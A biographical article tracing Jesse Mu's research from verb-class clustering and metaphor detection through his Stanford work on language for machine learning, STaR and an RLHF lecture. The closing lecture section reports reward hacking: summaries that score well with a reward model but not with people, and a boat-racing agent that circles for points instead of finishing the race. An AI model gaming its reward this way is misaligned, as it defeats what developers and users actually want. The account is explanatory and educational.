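# Jesse Mu: from language research at Stanford to safety research at Anthropic

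## Education and first language research, 2013 to 2018

Jesse Mu is a computer scientist at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, and has co-authored several of its papers on hidden behaviour in such models and their misuse. He came to this work by studying human language, first at Boston College and Cambridge and then in a doctorate at Stanford.

### Some terms

Natural language processing (NLP) is the field that builds computer systems to analyse and produce human language. For example, an NLP program might accept "Sally likes to read" but reject "Sally appreciates to read", which English speakers immediately recognise as wrong even though the two verbs mean nearly the same thing.

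One way to build such a program is with a neural network, which has many simple numerical units and learns the strengths of the connections between them from data. Sally's sentence enters the network as numbers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its connection strengths, adds them up and passes on a result, and the last unit gives the sentence a score. Before training, the scores are close to random. Training goes through many sentences, comparing each score with the right answer and adjusting the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error.

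A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Given "Sally likes to", it assigns a probability to every word that might come next, high for "read" and very low for "purple". To write text, it picks a word, adds it to the sentence and predicts again. Nobody has to mark the training sentences as right or wrong, because the text itself supplies the next word.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. After fine-tuning on a few thousand sentences from cookery books, the same model would more often write that Sally likes to bake. Reinforcement learning (RL) works by trial and error. The model might write several endings to Sally's sentence, and a reader, who doesn't have to write a correct ending, might give a point to each one that sounds like English. Training would then make the choices that earned points more likely.

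### Boston College, Madrid and Stanford

Mu entered Boston College in 2013 to study psychology, with a particular interest in language. A computer science course in his first semester led him to change his plan, according to The Heights, the student newspaper, and he graduated in 2017 with a degree in computer science and a minor in mathematics. He remained interested in psychology, describing himself in Boston College's *Student Profile* as having "one foot in Computer Science, and the other in Psychology."

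In his second year, Mu wanted to do research that combined the two subjects, but nobody at Boston College worked on natural language processing (NLP). James Gips, a professor of information systems, advised him on how to find a position elsewhere. Mu became a research assistant at MIT, working for Joshua Hartshorne, a postdoctoral researcher who used computational methods to study how children and adults learn language. Hartshorne joined Boston College's psychology department in January 2016, and the two continued working together there.

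Mu also worked in two other laboratories in the summers of 2015 and 2016. At Stanford, Boston College reported, he joined a computational psychology lab and studied WebPPL, a programming language for writing probabilistic models and working out what they imply. At the Technical University of Madrid, he worked on Parkinson's disease. Mu, Chaudhuri, Bielza and colleagues (2017), in *Parkinson's Disease Subtypes Identified from Cluster Analysis of Motor and Non-motor Symptoms*, sorted 904 patients by symptom severity and found four groups: mild, severe mainly in movement, severe mainly in other symptoms such as sleep and mood, and severe in both. Their method, cluster analysis, groups cases by similarity without predefined categories. Mu's first full paper on language applied the same idea to verbs.

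In 2016 Mu won a Goldwater Scholarship, a US award for undergraduates in the sciences, mathematics and engineering. In 2017 Mu was one of 15 students to win a Churchill Scholarship, which pays for a year of master's study at Cambridge.

The Heights also reported in 2017 that Mu would intern that summer on the team behind Amazon's Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Whether he did is unconfirmed. His personal home page doesn't mention Amazon, but the only research stays it lists are from his doctoral years, so the omission proves little.

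### Which verbs fit which sentences

Mu's work with Hartshorne concerned how verbs combine with their arguments, the people and things that take part in an event. Each verb allows only certain arrangements of its arguments. Linguists call each arrangement a syntactic frame, and the set of frames a verb allows is its argument structure. For example, "like" and "appreciate" both fit the frame in "Sally likes books", but only "like" fits the frame in "Sally likes to read". How children learn these limits is a central question in the study of language acquisition.

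Most theories sort verbs into classes that allow similar frames, and many arrange the classes in a hierarchy, with narrow classes inside broader ones. The evidence came largely from small sets of verbs. Mu, O'Donnell and Hartshorne (2016) had already pointed out this weakness in a short conference abstract, *Unsupervised learning of VerbNet argument structure*. Timothy O'Donnell, the third member of the team, was a linguist then at MIT and later at McGill University.

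The full study, *Evaluating Hierarchies of Verb Argument Structure with Hierarchical Clustering* (Mu, Hartshorne and O'Donnell, 2017), appeared a year later. It used data from VerbNet, the largest catalogue of English verbs and their frames, whose hierarchy linguists had built by hand over many years. At the bottom of the hierarchy are subclasses, whose members take exactly the same frames. Above them are standard classes, and at the top are 101 superclasses with no links to one another. Mu and his colleagues tested whether an algorithm given the frames but not the classes would produce the same hierarchy.

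They turned the catalogue into a table with a row for each of 6,334 verbs and a column for each of 1,613 frames. A cell held a 1 if VerbNet lists that verb with that frame and a 0 otherwise. They grouped the verbs using Bayesian hierarchical clustering, which starts with each verb in its own group and merges groups step by step into a tree. For each possible merge, the algorithm calculates the probability *p* that one statistical model, rather than two or more, produced the rows of both groups. Where *p* is below 0.5, the evidence is against merging, and cutting the tree at those points leaves a flat set of clusters.

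Mu and his co-authors compared the clusters with VerbNet's classes using two scores from 0 to 1. Homogeneity is 1 if no cluster mixes verbs from different classes, and completeness is 1 if no class is split between clusters. Against the superclasses, the clusters scored 0.88 for homogeneity and 0.72 for completeness, while random assignment scored 0.31 on both. They also compared the whole trees by drawing the two side by side, joining matching entries with lines and counting how often the lines crossed, as a share of the worst possible case. The result was 0.20, against 0.66 for a random baseline.

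The two hierarchies agree closely, but they are not independent. The algorithm worked from VerbNet's own record of which verb takes which frame, so it inherited the linguists' judgements about those pairings. At the lowest level, completeness was bound to be 1 because members of a subclass have identical rows and always landed in the same cluster. Homogeneity there was 0.83. The comparison supports the narrower but still useful claim that, given those judgements, the broader classes follow from the pattern of frames and do not depend on the taste of the people who drew them up.

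A second experiment tested whether the hierarchy reflects speakers' own knowledge of verbs. If so, people should more readily accept a verb in an unfamiliar frame when closely related verbs take that frame. Mu and colleagues picked 10 frames and 10 verbs for each, and had 50 native English speakers rate the resulting 100 sentences from 1 to 5. The sentences were deliberately bare, with templates such as "He [verb] through the place". VerbNet lists "hum" with this frame, but not "motor" or "regard". A class related to that of "motor" takes the frame, but no class related to that of "regard" does.

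In line with the hierarchy, verbs with relatives that take the frame scored significantly higher than verbs without such relatives. But ratings varied widely within each group, and some sentences that VerbNet counts as proper English scored low, such as "There flew a thing for the place", which averaged 2.4. The algorithm's finer-grained probabilities correlated with the ratings at 0.59 but did not predict them significantly better than VerbNet's three coarse categories. The three researchers concluded that a simple hierarchy captures part of what speakers know but is too crude to explain all of it. They suggested trying models in which a verb can belong to several overlapping classes.

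### Mu's views in 2017

Interviews about his scholarships give the fullest account of what Mu thought about his field as a student. In a Boston College newsletter profile (2017), he defined NLP as the study of "computers that can process, speak, and understand human language" and said he expected speech products to become the next way for people to interact with computers. When the Churchill award was announced, he said that Siri and the Echo were progress, but that computers that could "truly communicate with humans" were still some way off.

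Around his graduation, Mu told Boston College that most NLP research dealt only with English, and asked how the technology could serve speakers of other languages. He called himself "a fairly strong technocrat" but said in the same answer that technology can be a barrier to good relationships and does not replace communication between people. He thought it could go on improving lives so long as people kept discussing its ethics. He did not mention that an AI system might behave in ways its developers did not intend, a problem he later worked on at Anthropic.

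Mu told Boston College in 2016 that he had long wavered between research and software engineering, and had chosen research for its "more interesting and challenging problems." The Goldwater award confirmed the choice. A year later he was leaning towards industry over a university post, because technology companies had the customers and the data to affect many people at once. He told The Heights that the idea of writing code that reaches millions of users excited him. He had also come to believe that a person can serve the common good in any career, "no matter how technical or specialized."

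### Cambridge and the metaphor study

Mu took an MPhil in Advanced Computer Science at Cambridge in 2017 and 2018, planning to work with Anna Korhonen of the university's Language Technology Laboratory on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. The paper that credits the Churchill Scholarship uses embeddings, but it is about metaphor, and Mu wrote it with Helen Yannakoudakis of Cambridge and Ekaterina Shutova of the University of Amsterdam.

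Programs that detect metaphors had mostly examined a verb with its subject and object, or at most one sentence. Mu, Yannakoudakis and Shutova (2019), in *Learning Outside the Box*, argued that they often need more context. The phrase "drowning students" can be literal or metaphorical, depending on whether the passage is about water or homework. In another of their examples, "He stayed in, and the recession worsened," readers need the previous sentence to know that the man stayed in the ERM, the European system of linked exchange rates, and not in a house.

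They tested the idea on verbs that human annotators had marked as literal or metaphorical in British academic prose, news, fiction and conversation, with 17,240 examples for training and 5,873 for testing. One version of the test gave the program an embedding of the verb alone, another added the verb's subject and object, and the last added the surrounding paragraph, which averaged about 97 words and punctuation marks. A classifier built from simple decision trees then labelled each verb as literal or metaphorical. Neural networks supplied some of the embeddings.

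The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of verbs labelled metaphorical that really are) with recall *R* (the share of real metaphors that the program finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With the best of four kinds of embedding, the score out of 100 rose from 60.9 for the verb alone to 63.6 with subject and object and 66.8 with the paragraph. The paragraph raised the score by roughly two to three points for all four kinds. The gain was modest, but it brought a simple system within 0.4 points of the combination of 20 neural networks that won a 2018 competition on the same data.

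To see why the paragraph helped, Mu and colleagues read 100 examples by hand. Only 11 needed the paragraph for a correct reading; the sentence or less was enough for the rest. Because the program improved more broadly than this, they inferred that a paragraph is a useful hint even when a human reader doesn't need it. In this sample and in samples of the program's errors, they found 31 distinct cases that needed wider context. Eleven of these remained unclear even with the whole paragraph, and most of those came from conversation. Some of the annotators' labels were also borderline judgements.

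Researchers have since turned to general-purpose language models to identify metaphors. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) compares ways of preparing a model for the task, including fine-tuning.

In April 2018, before finishing his master's, Mu won a Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). About 12,000 people had applied for 2,000 places, he said in Boston College's *Jesse Mu Awarded NSF GRFP Fellowship* (2018). The fellowship paid $34,000 a year for living expenses and $12,000 a year towards tuition for three years. Stanford had already let him defer a doctoral place for his year at Cambridge, and he planned to start there that autumn on "natural language processing, psycholinguistics, and machine learning."

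## Doctoral research on language as a tool for machine learning, 2018 to 2023

Mu began his doctorate at Stanford in autumn 2018 under Noah Goodman, who worked in both the computer science and psychology departments. People use language to teach, understand and work with one another, and Mu looked for a machine learning counterpart to each of these uses in his dissertation, *Operationalizing language for machine learning* (2023). The part on supervision uses language to train systems, the part on interpretation uses it to explain what happens inside them, and the part on communication studies the signals they invent when they have to cooperate.

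The other members of the dissertation committee were Jacob Andreas of MIT and Percy Liang of Stanford, each of whom wrote one of the main papers with Mu. Mu also lists research stays at MIT's LINGO group, at FAIR (Meta's AI research laboratory) and at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His NSF fellowship supported the earlier papers, and a fellowship from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy supported the later work. He was first author of the four papers described below. dblp's *Jesse Mu* also lists work from these years on large language models, including STaR, a way of training them to reason, and gist tokens, a way of shortening the instructions given to them.

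### Supervision: captions for an image classifier

A classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, normally learns from many labelled examples, but people often need only a sentence. Stanford AI Lab's blog post about the research, *learning from language* (2020), gives the example of pictures of coloured squares that fall into two groups. The phrase "at least 2 red squares" conveys a rule that a program would otherwise have to work out from many pictures. But to use the phrase, the program must connect "red" and "square" to the right parts of each picture. Earlier systems translated sentences into logical formulas, which worked only for simple subjects and a limited range of phrasing.

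In *Shaping Visual Representations with Language for Few-Shot Classification*, Mu, Liang and Goodman (2019) tested whether captions could help an image classifier even if they were available only during training. For example, a classifier that has learned from descriptions of other birds may pick out the belly colour of a new kind of bird even if that bird has no description.

In few-shot classification, a program gets only a few examples of each new category. In the bird test, the program received one photograph of each of five species absent from its training, then had to match other photographs to those species. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

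The researchers started with a prototype network. In this method, a neural network *f* turns each picture *x* into a list of numbers. The average of the lists for a category's *K* example pictures is the category's prototype, *c*:

*c* = [*f*(*x*₁) + … + *f*(*x*ₖ)] / *K*

The program assigns a new picture to the category with the most similar prototype, and training adjusts *f* to reduce the errors. Mu and his co-authors added a small language model that tries to write a category's captions from its prototype. Training then reduced a combined error:

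total error = classification error + *λ* × caption error

Here *λ* sets how much the captions count. The language model can reliably write "red belly" only if the prototype contains information about bellies, so reducing the caption error tends to make *f* record the features that people mention. After training, the researchers discarded the language model and classified pictures with *f* alone. The Stanford post compares this to training the model to "think out loud".

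Captions raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.2% on the birds and from 60.6% to 67.3% on ShapeWorld, a set of artificial pictures of coloured shapes. Using more than twenty captions per bird species added little. An earlier method by Andreas and two colleagues, which generates a caption for each new category and then uses it to classify pictures, did almost as well on the shapes (66.6%). On the birds it scored only 54.0%, worse than the classifier without captions, and some of its captions were factually wrong. The benefit therefore seems to come from how captions affect *f* during training, not from having a caption to consult later.

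The team also damaged the captions to see what mattered. Scrambling the words within each caption hurt accuracy on the birds but made surprisingly little difference on the shapes. Swapping captions between tasks hurt accuracy on the shapes, but the bird classifier still did no worse than one without captions. Mu and colleagues acknowledged that lists of attributes, such as colour and size, would probably bring similar gains. They favoured language partly for practical reasons, because people find it more natural to write and nobody has to decide in advance which features are relevant.

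### Supervision: messages for a game-playing agent

During an internship at FAIR in autumn 2021, Mu took the idea to reinforcement learning (RL), where researchers call the learning program an agent. Many tasks give a reward only at the very end, so an agent that must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball may wander for a long time without earning anything. A common remedy is to add a bonus for exploring:

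training reward = task reward + *λ* × exploration bonus

Deciding what counts as exploring is the hard part. In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration with Language Abstractions*, Mu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) gave the example of an agent that has to make an omelette and starts in the kitchen of a large house. Rewarding it for each new place it visits would send it through all the rooms, when it would do better to stay in the kitchen and use the stove.

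They worked with games that produce short messages, such as "you kill the minotaur!", and adapted two existing exploration methods to use these messages. The first, AMIGo, trains a teacher and a student together. The teacher picks a location on the map, and the student earns a bonus for reaching it. The teacher earns a reward if the student needs more than a set number of steps, and a penalty if the student arrives sooner or not at all. That number goes up by one each time the student reaches ten goals in a row, so the goals become harder. In the language version, L-AMIGo, the goal is a message, and the student must bring about the situation that the message describes. Because a goal such as "go to the red door" makes no sense on a level without a red door, L-AMIGo also trains a network to estimate which goals the student can reach.

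The other method, NovelD, gives the agent a bonus for moving from a familiar situation to a less familiar one. If *N* measures how novel a situation is and *α* is a constant, the bonus is:

max(*N*(new situation) − *α* × *N*(previous situation), 0)

The agent gets this bonus only the first time it reaches a situation in each round of play. L-NovelD keeps the bonus and adds a second one, calculated by applying the same formula to the messages.

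The test tasks came from MiniGrid, a set of mazes with keys, doors and boxes, and MiniHack, which is based on the dungeon game NetHack. Across all 13 tasks, L-AMIGo scored 47% higher than AMIGo and L-NovelD scored 85% higher than NovelD. The advantage tended to grow with the size of the environment. In one MiniHack task, the agent must use a magic wand to kill a minotaur. AMIGo beat L-AMIGo on the medium version but learned nothing on the hard version, where the agent also has to search a larger room for the wand. A larger room has many more locations to propose as goals, but the set of messages stays about the same.

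To test whether the wording mattered, the researchers replaced each message with an arbitrary number, so that "go to the red door" and "go to the blue door" no longer had anything in common. The agents still did well. L-AMIGo scored 32% higher with real messages than with numbers, but L-NovelD showed no significant difference. The benefit came mostly from messages grouping many situations under one label, and less from the meaning of the words.

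In an interview dated 2 April 2022 by Let's Play Index's *Author Interview* page and transcribed on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, Yannic Kilcher, who reviews machine-learning papers on YouTube, asked Mu whether the method was "just adding extra data". Mu agreed that this was a fair point. He had described the work as swapping language in, but said this was accurate only for L-AMIGo, where messages replace map locations, whereas L-NovelD adds them. He argued that the open question was how to use the data, and compared the problem to fine-tuning a language model on human preferences, which also means adding data to get better results. He said language might not have helped at all, because most of the messages were irrelevant to the task.

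The experiments support his answer, showing that having the game's messages was not enough. On MiniHack, the ordinary versions of AMIGo and NovelD already received these messages as part of their input, but the language versions still did better overall. A simpler agent that earned a fixed bonus for every message also failed.

Mu also told Kilcher that the project began as an attempt to build the best exploration method. Then NovelD came out and did better than L-AMIGo in some environments, so the team asked instead whether adding language improves existing methods. The results so far apply to games that supply accurate messages automatically. As a next step, Mu suggested training a model to write the messages. He thought household robots that use language to explore were still far off.

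### Interpretation: describing what a neuron responds to

Language can also describe what a network has already learned. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) developed a way to describe a network's individual neurons. An earlier method, Network Dissection, labelled each neuron with the one concept, such as "dog", that best matched its high output values (activations). Mu and Andreas allowed combinations of concepts, such as "water or river, but not blue".

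They applied the method to 512 neurons near the end of a network that recognises scenes. They ran it on pictures in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each of 1,105 concepts, including scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. For each neuron, they counted the highest 0.5% of activations as "on" and the rest as "off". This gave two sets of pixels to compare: those where the neuron is on, *N*, and those that fit a concept, *C*. The score is the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them, known as intersection over union (IoU):

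IoU = |*N* ∩ *C*| / |*N* ∪ *C*|

A perfect match scores 1, and two sets with no pixels in common score 0. In an invented example, a neuron is on at 100 pixels, people have marked 120 pixels as water, and 60 pixels are in both sets. Then 100 + 120 − 60 = 160 pixels are in at least one set, and the score for "water" is 60/160, or about 0.38.

If "river" adds 40 pixels and the neuron is on at 25 of them, the score for "water OR river" is 85/175, or 0.49. If 50 of the 160 water and river pixels are blue, and the neuron is on at only 5 of those, then excluding blue leaves 110 pixels, and the neuron is on at 80 of them. The score for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" rises to 80/130, or 0.62.

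There are far too many combinations to try, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each of them with AND, OR or NOT and another concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. This can miss the best long formula if it builds on a short one that the search has dropped. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) designed a search that is certain to find the best formula of a given length under the usual restrictions. They found that beam search had missed it for 10% to 40% of explanations when concepts overlapped.

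Longer formulas fitted better, and the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron that Network Dissection would label "bullring" responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

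The two researchers also studied a network for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many of its neurons had learned crude shortcuts. For example, one responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the network towards answering "contradiction".

They then compared each neuron's IoU score with the accuracy of the whole network when that neuron was on. In the scene network, accuracy tended to be higher when better-explained neurons were on (a correlation of 0.31). In the sentence network it tended to be lower (−0.60), probably because a neuron that a simple rule can describe is following a shortcut.

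The explanations also helped Mu and Andreas predict errors. They looked for neurons that were strongly connected to an answer but had an explanation that seemed wrong for it, then edited an input to turn the neuron on or off. For instance, the neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto", and so did several other networks. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor produced the answer "clean room".

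The same approach worked on sentences. Given "Three women prepare a meal in a kitchen", the network correctly judged that "The ladies are cooking" follows. When Mu and Andreas changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true, the network wrongly answered "contradiction". They made these examples by hand. The igloo worked reliably at different sizes and positions, but an edit meant to change "street" to "fire escape" was less reliable.

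These explanations show which concepts tend to coincide with a neuron's high activations. Mu and Andreas warned against treating them as proof that the network uses those concepts to reach its decisions. The lack of an explanation also doesn't prove that a concept is missing from the network, because the network may spread the concept across many neurons, or nobody may have labeled it in the images. Even with ten concepts per explanation, the overlap between a neuron's active regions and the regions matching its explanation averaged only about a tenth of their combined area.

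Researchers now often have language models write the descriptions, which removes the need for a fixed list of concepts. Andreas took part in this shift, co-writing a 2022 paper on natural-language descriptions of visual features. In *NeuronScope*, a recent example, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a system to explain neurons in language models. It collects the passages that activate a neuron most strongly and uses a language model to draft a description of what they have in common. The system breaks the draft into simple conditions and groups similar ones, treating each group as a separate meaning. It then rewrites each description several times, checking how well it predicts the neuron's activations on other text.

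Liu and colleagues found an average of about five meanings per neuron in one model and between two and three in two others. Rewriting raised the correlation between predicted and actual activations by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, bringing it to between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer. The descriptions are richer than logical formulas but leave much of a neuron's behaviour unexplained.

### Communication: why categories produce more systematic signals

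The last part of the dissertation concerns languages that neural networks develop through training. In a signalling game, a teacher network receives some pictures and sends a message, which a student network uses to pick out the right ones. The messages are strings of symbols with no meaning at first. Training rewards both networks when the student chooses correctly, so they gradually develop a shared code. Such codes often work well but make no sense to people.

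Mu and Goodman (2021), in *Emergent Communication of Generalizations*, blamed the usual form of the game, in which the teacher must identify a single object and both players see the same picture of it. The teacher can succeed by describing an accidental detail, such as the exact shade of a few pixels, and can describe two red triangles quite differently. Human language also has to convey categories, as when a parent warns a child about all lions, including those that neither of them has seen.

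They compared this reference game with two others. In the set reference game, the targets are several different objects that fit a concept, such as red triangles of different sizes in different positions, and both players see the same pictures. The message must cover all the triangles, so a detail of only one no longer helps. In the concept game, the teacher and student see different examples of the concept, so even details that the teacher's triangles happen to share are of little use.

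Mu and Goodman measured how systematic the messages were in two ways. Conditional entropy measures how much the messages for one concept vary, and is 0 if the teacher always sends the same one. Adjusted mutual information (AMI) measures how closely messages and concepts correspond, from about 0 for a chance match to 1 for a perfect one. These are the results for the ShapeWorld pictures, with the student's accuracy on concepts that were absent from training:

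| Game | Conditional entropy | AMI | Accuracy on new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 7.3 | 0.04 | 98% |
| Set reference | 3.9 | 0.59 | 87% |
| Concept | 2.4 | 0.66 | 75% |

The pattern was the same with photographs of birds, though the messages were less systematic. AMI rose from 0.05 in the reference game to 0.26 in the concept game. In the shape version of the concept game, one teacher usually sent "deeee" for a red triangle, where each letter stands for a symbol. Teachers in the reference game sent many different messages for a red triangle.

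Accuracy fell because the new games are harder. They also covered 312 concepts instead of 30, so the rows of the table are not perfectly comparable. But when Mu and Goodman had all the pairs play the reference game, those trained on the concept game still had an AMI of 0.60, compared with 0.04 for those trained on the reference game. On the concept game, pairs trained on the reference game scored 50%, no better than guessing, while pairs trained on the set reference game scored 90%.

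In human language, the phrase "red triangle" combines the words for its two parts, but a systematic code need not work this way. To test whether the teachers' codes did, Mu and Goodman trained another model to combine a teacher's messages for two simple concepts into one message for both. They then gave the student this model's messages for new combinations. In the concept game, the student was 70% accurate with these messages, compared with 84% with the teacher's own messages and 50% with random ones. The codes had some of this structure, but not always in a form that people would recognise. One teacher's message for "yellow triangle" joined symbols from its messages for "yellow" and "triangle", while its message for "green triangle" used symbols from "green" and none from "triangle".

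## The turn to large language models and the move to Anthropic, 2021 to 2023

In April 2021, about halfway through his doctorate, Mu won a fellowship for researchers concerned with the long-term effects of AI. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), the grant-maker had 397 applicants. It looked for strong academic work, technical knowledge and careful thinking, and for people who wanted to put AI's large-scale, long-term effects at the centre of their research. It set aside about $1 million over five years for the 2021 class. (The announcement counts four fellows but profiles five.)

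The award came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. The organisation thought AI might change civilisation as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had, most likely for the better but with significant risks. Fellows could decide which research would help most, and Open Philanthropy planned to bring them together once or twice a year.

Mu's profile describes an interest in using language and communication to make machine-learning models easier to interpret and better at generalising, especially models that also handle images or act in an environment. It does not mention risk, whereas the profile of another fellow, Collin Burns, mentions aligning AI with human values. The award links Mu to long-term concerns about AI roughly two years before he joined Anthropic, but it is better evidence of Open Philanthropy's aims than of Mu's beliefs, and it does not show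 why he later took the job.

### Active learning: choosing which examples to ask about

In 2022 Mu co-wrote two papers on pretrained models, which have already learned from a large general dataset and so need few examples of a new task. But a few examples can fit several tasks, a problem that Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) called task ambiguity in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*. They gave the example of a classifier trained on red squares and blue circles. The examples don't show whether to sort by colour or by shape, so the right answer for a blue square is undefined. The paper's three lead authors were credited equally, and Mu was listed fourth and Goodman last.

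Their remedy was active learning, in which the model selects the examples that people label. The model starts with fine-tuning on a small labelled set. It then calculates the probability *p* of each possible label *y* for every example *x* in an unlabelled pool, and people label the examples with the highest value of:

*a*(*x*) = −max *p*(*y* | *x*)

These are the examples where even the model's best guess has a low probability. Suppose the model gives its best guess a probability of 0.95 for a new red square and 0.5 for a blue one. It selects the blue square, and the label shows whether colour or shape matters. The model then trains again with the new labels, and the process repeats.

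One test used photographs of land birds and water birds on edited backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appeared on the matching background, so a model could do well from the background alone. Active learning beat random selection by 11 percentage points and needed only a fifth of the labels to equal random selection's final accuracy. The model selected birds on the wrong background far more often than chance, although it had no information that backgrounds were a problem. On the three other datasets, the gains ranged from 1 to 9 points, and random selection needed 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels.

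Active learning either did not help or did harm when the model had no pretraining. Tamkin and his co-authors suspected that pretraining separates features such as bird and background inside the model. To check, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal numbers to identify both at once. The classifier was right 40% of the time when the model was pretrained and 31% when it was not, compared with 25% for guessing. This supports their explanation, though the difference is modest.

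*Plex* (2022) also reports that large pretrained models are good at active learning, but the saving is smaller, at about 20% to 30% of the labels. A smaller saving on ordinary image collections would make sense, because Tamkin and colleagues found that the benefit shrank as they made the bird task less ambiguous. Their method failed to beat random selection on tissue samples and satellite images, which look very different from the pictures used in pretraining. It also needs accurate labels and a pool that contains the examples that resolve the ambiguity, such as blue squares.

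The paper has some connection to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It cites an alignment research agenda in which Jessica Taylor and three others called active learning a promising answer to ambiguity, but one that had yet to succeed in practice. Its acknowledgments list Ethan Perez, who commented on the paper and later co-wrote several papers with Mu on the safety of language models.

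### STaR: learning from reasoning that worked

Language models often do better on hard questions when they write out their reasoning before answering. Teaching them to do this by fine-tuning normally takes thousands of written explanations. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, needed only about ten to start with, plus a large set of questions with known answers. The name is short for "Self-Taught Reasoner". Eric Zelikman and Yuhuai Wu contributed equally, Mu was third author and Goodman was last. The method is a loop:

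1. The model sees the few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they reveal the answer as a hint and have it try again. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, they keep it but delete the hint, as if the model had managed alone.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept, and use the result to start again.

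Without the hints, the model gets no training on questions it fails, so the loop eventually stops making progress. One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Given the answer "grocery cart" as a hint, the model can work backwards and explain that it should be a place where groceries go before checkout.

The researchers used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers. The table gives its accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

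| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only, no fine-tuning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuning on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% | 10.7% |

STaR's best score on CommonsenseQA was close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model 30 times larger. On addition of numbers with up to five digits, STaR reached 89.5% after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for training without reasoning. Hints helped the model learn to add numbers of several lengths at once, but they made little difference on GSM8K, where the best version solved about one problem in ten.

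STaR checks only the final answer, so it can accept bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. On a question with five choices, a random guess is right a fifth of the time. Some of the accepted reasoning was only an assertion that the chosen answer fitted the question, with no explanation of why. The model also has to be able to solve some problems at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

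Zelikman and his co-authors noted that the loop approximates reinforcement learning (RL) with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is its main link to today's reasoning models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says RL is central to systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly because a computer can check the answers to many reasoning tasks. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) puts STaR and DeepSeek-R1 in the same family of methods.

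They are different methods, however. *RAVR* (2025) points out that STaR alternates between fine-tuning and writing reasoning, so it is not a single end-to-end process. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as its main point of comparison, warns that this style of training often harms calibration, meaning the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

A more direct claim of influence has weaker support. In a Reuters report excerpted in Human Progress' *OpenAI Working on New Reasoning Technology*, an unnamed source said that Strawberry, an OpenAI reasoning project, had similarities to STaR. That does not establish that OpenAI built on the Stanford work. Goodman told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence.

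### The Stanford lecture on RLHF

In early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, Mu lectured on how developers turn a language model into an assistant in CS224N, Stanford's course on NLP with deep learning. There is an unofficial transcript of the lecture (Mu, 2023, in *Prompting, Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) and a copy of its slides for a University of Southern California course (Mu, 2023, in *CSCI567 Machine Learning*).

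Mu began by explaining that predicting text is different from helping people. GPT-3 might respond to the request "explain the moon landing" with a list of similar requests, because such lists exist on the internet. One remedy is instruction fine-tuning, in which developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses. One dataset Mu cited had over 1,600 kinds of task and 3 million examples. If the tasks are varied enough, the model also learns to follow instructions for tasks outside the dataset.

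Good responses are expensive to collect, and Mu also pointed out subtler problems. A story about a dog and her pet grasshopper has no single right version, but the model learns to imitate the one or two in the data. Training also treats all wrong words alike. If the text calls *Avatar* a fantasy show, the model gets the same penalty for "adventure", which is still true, as for "musical", which is false.

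Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) aims to train a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, which is more reliable than asking them for scores. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which gives higher scores to the outputs that people would choose. The language model then writes new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

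Mu gave a simple example in which any sentence containing the word "cat" earns 1 and every other sentence earns 0. The calculation then reduces to ordinary training on the sentences that contain "cat". STaR does much the same with correct answers.

In practice, RLHF also includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. For an output *s*, the full reward is:

reward = *RM*(*s*) − *β* × log(*p*(*s*) / *p*₀(*s*))

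*RM* is the reward model's score, *p* and *p*₀ are the probabilities of the output under the new and original models, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. If training makes an output 100 times as likely, the penalty is about 4.6*β*.

Mu presented an experiment on summaries in which researchers removed the penalty. The reward model predicted that people would like the summaries more and more, but people's actual approval peaked and then collapsed. This is an example of reward hacking, where a system earns a high reward without doing what its developers want. In another example, an agent in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect bonus points, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race.

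Mu argued that fixing the score in the boat game would not remove the underlying difficulty. He called it "even more naive" to think that a single number could capture all human preferences. He also suggested that RLHF might be one reason chatbots make up facts, because it rewards answers that seem helpful and authoritative whether or not they are true. He added that a model of people's preferences is even less reliable than the preferences themselves.

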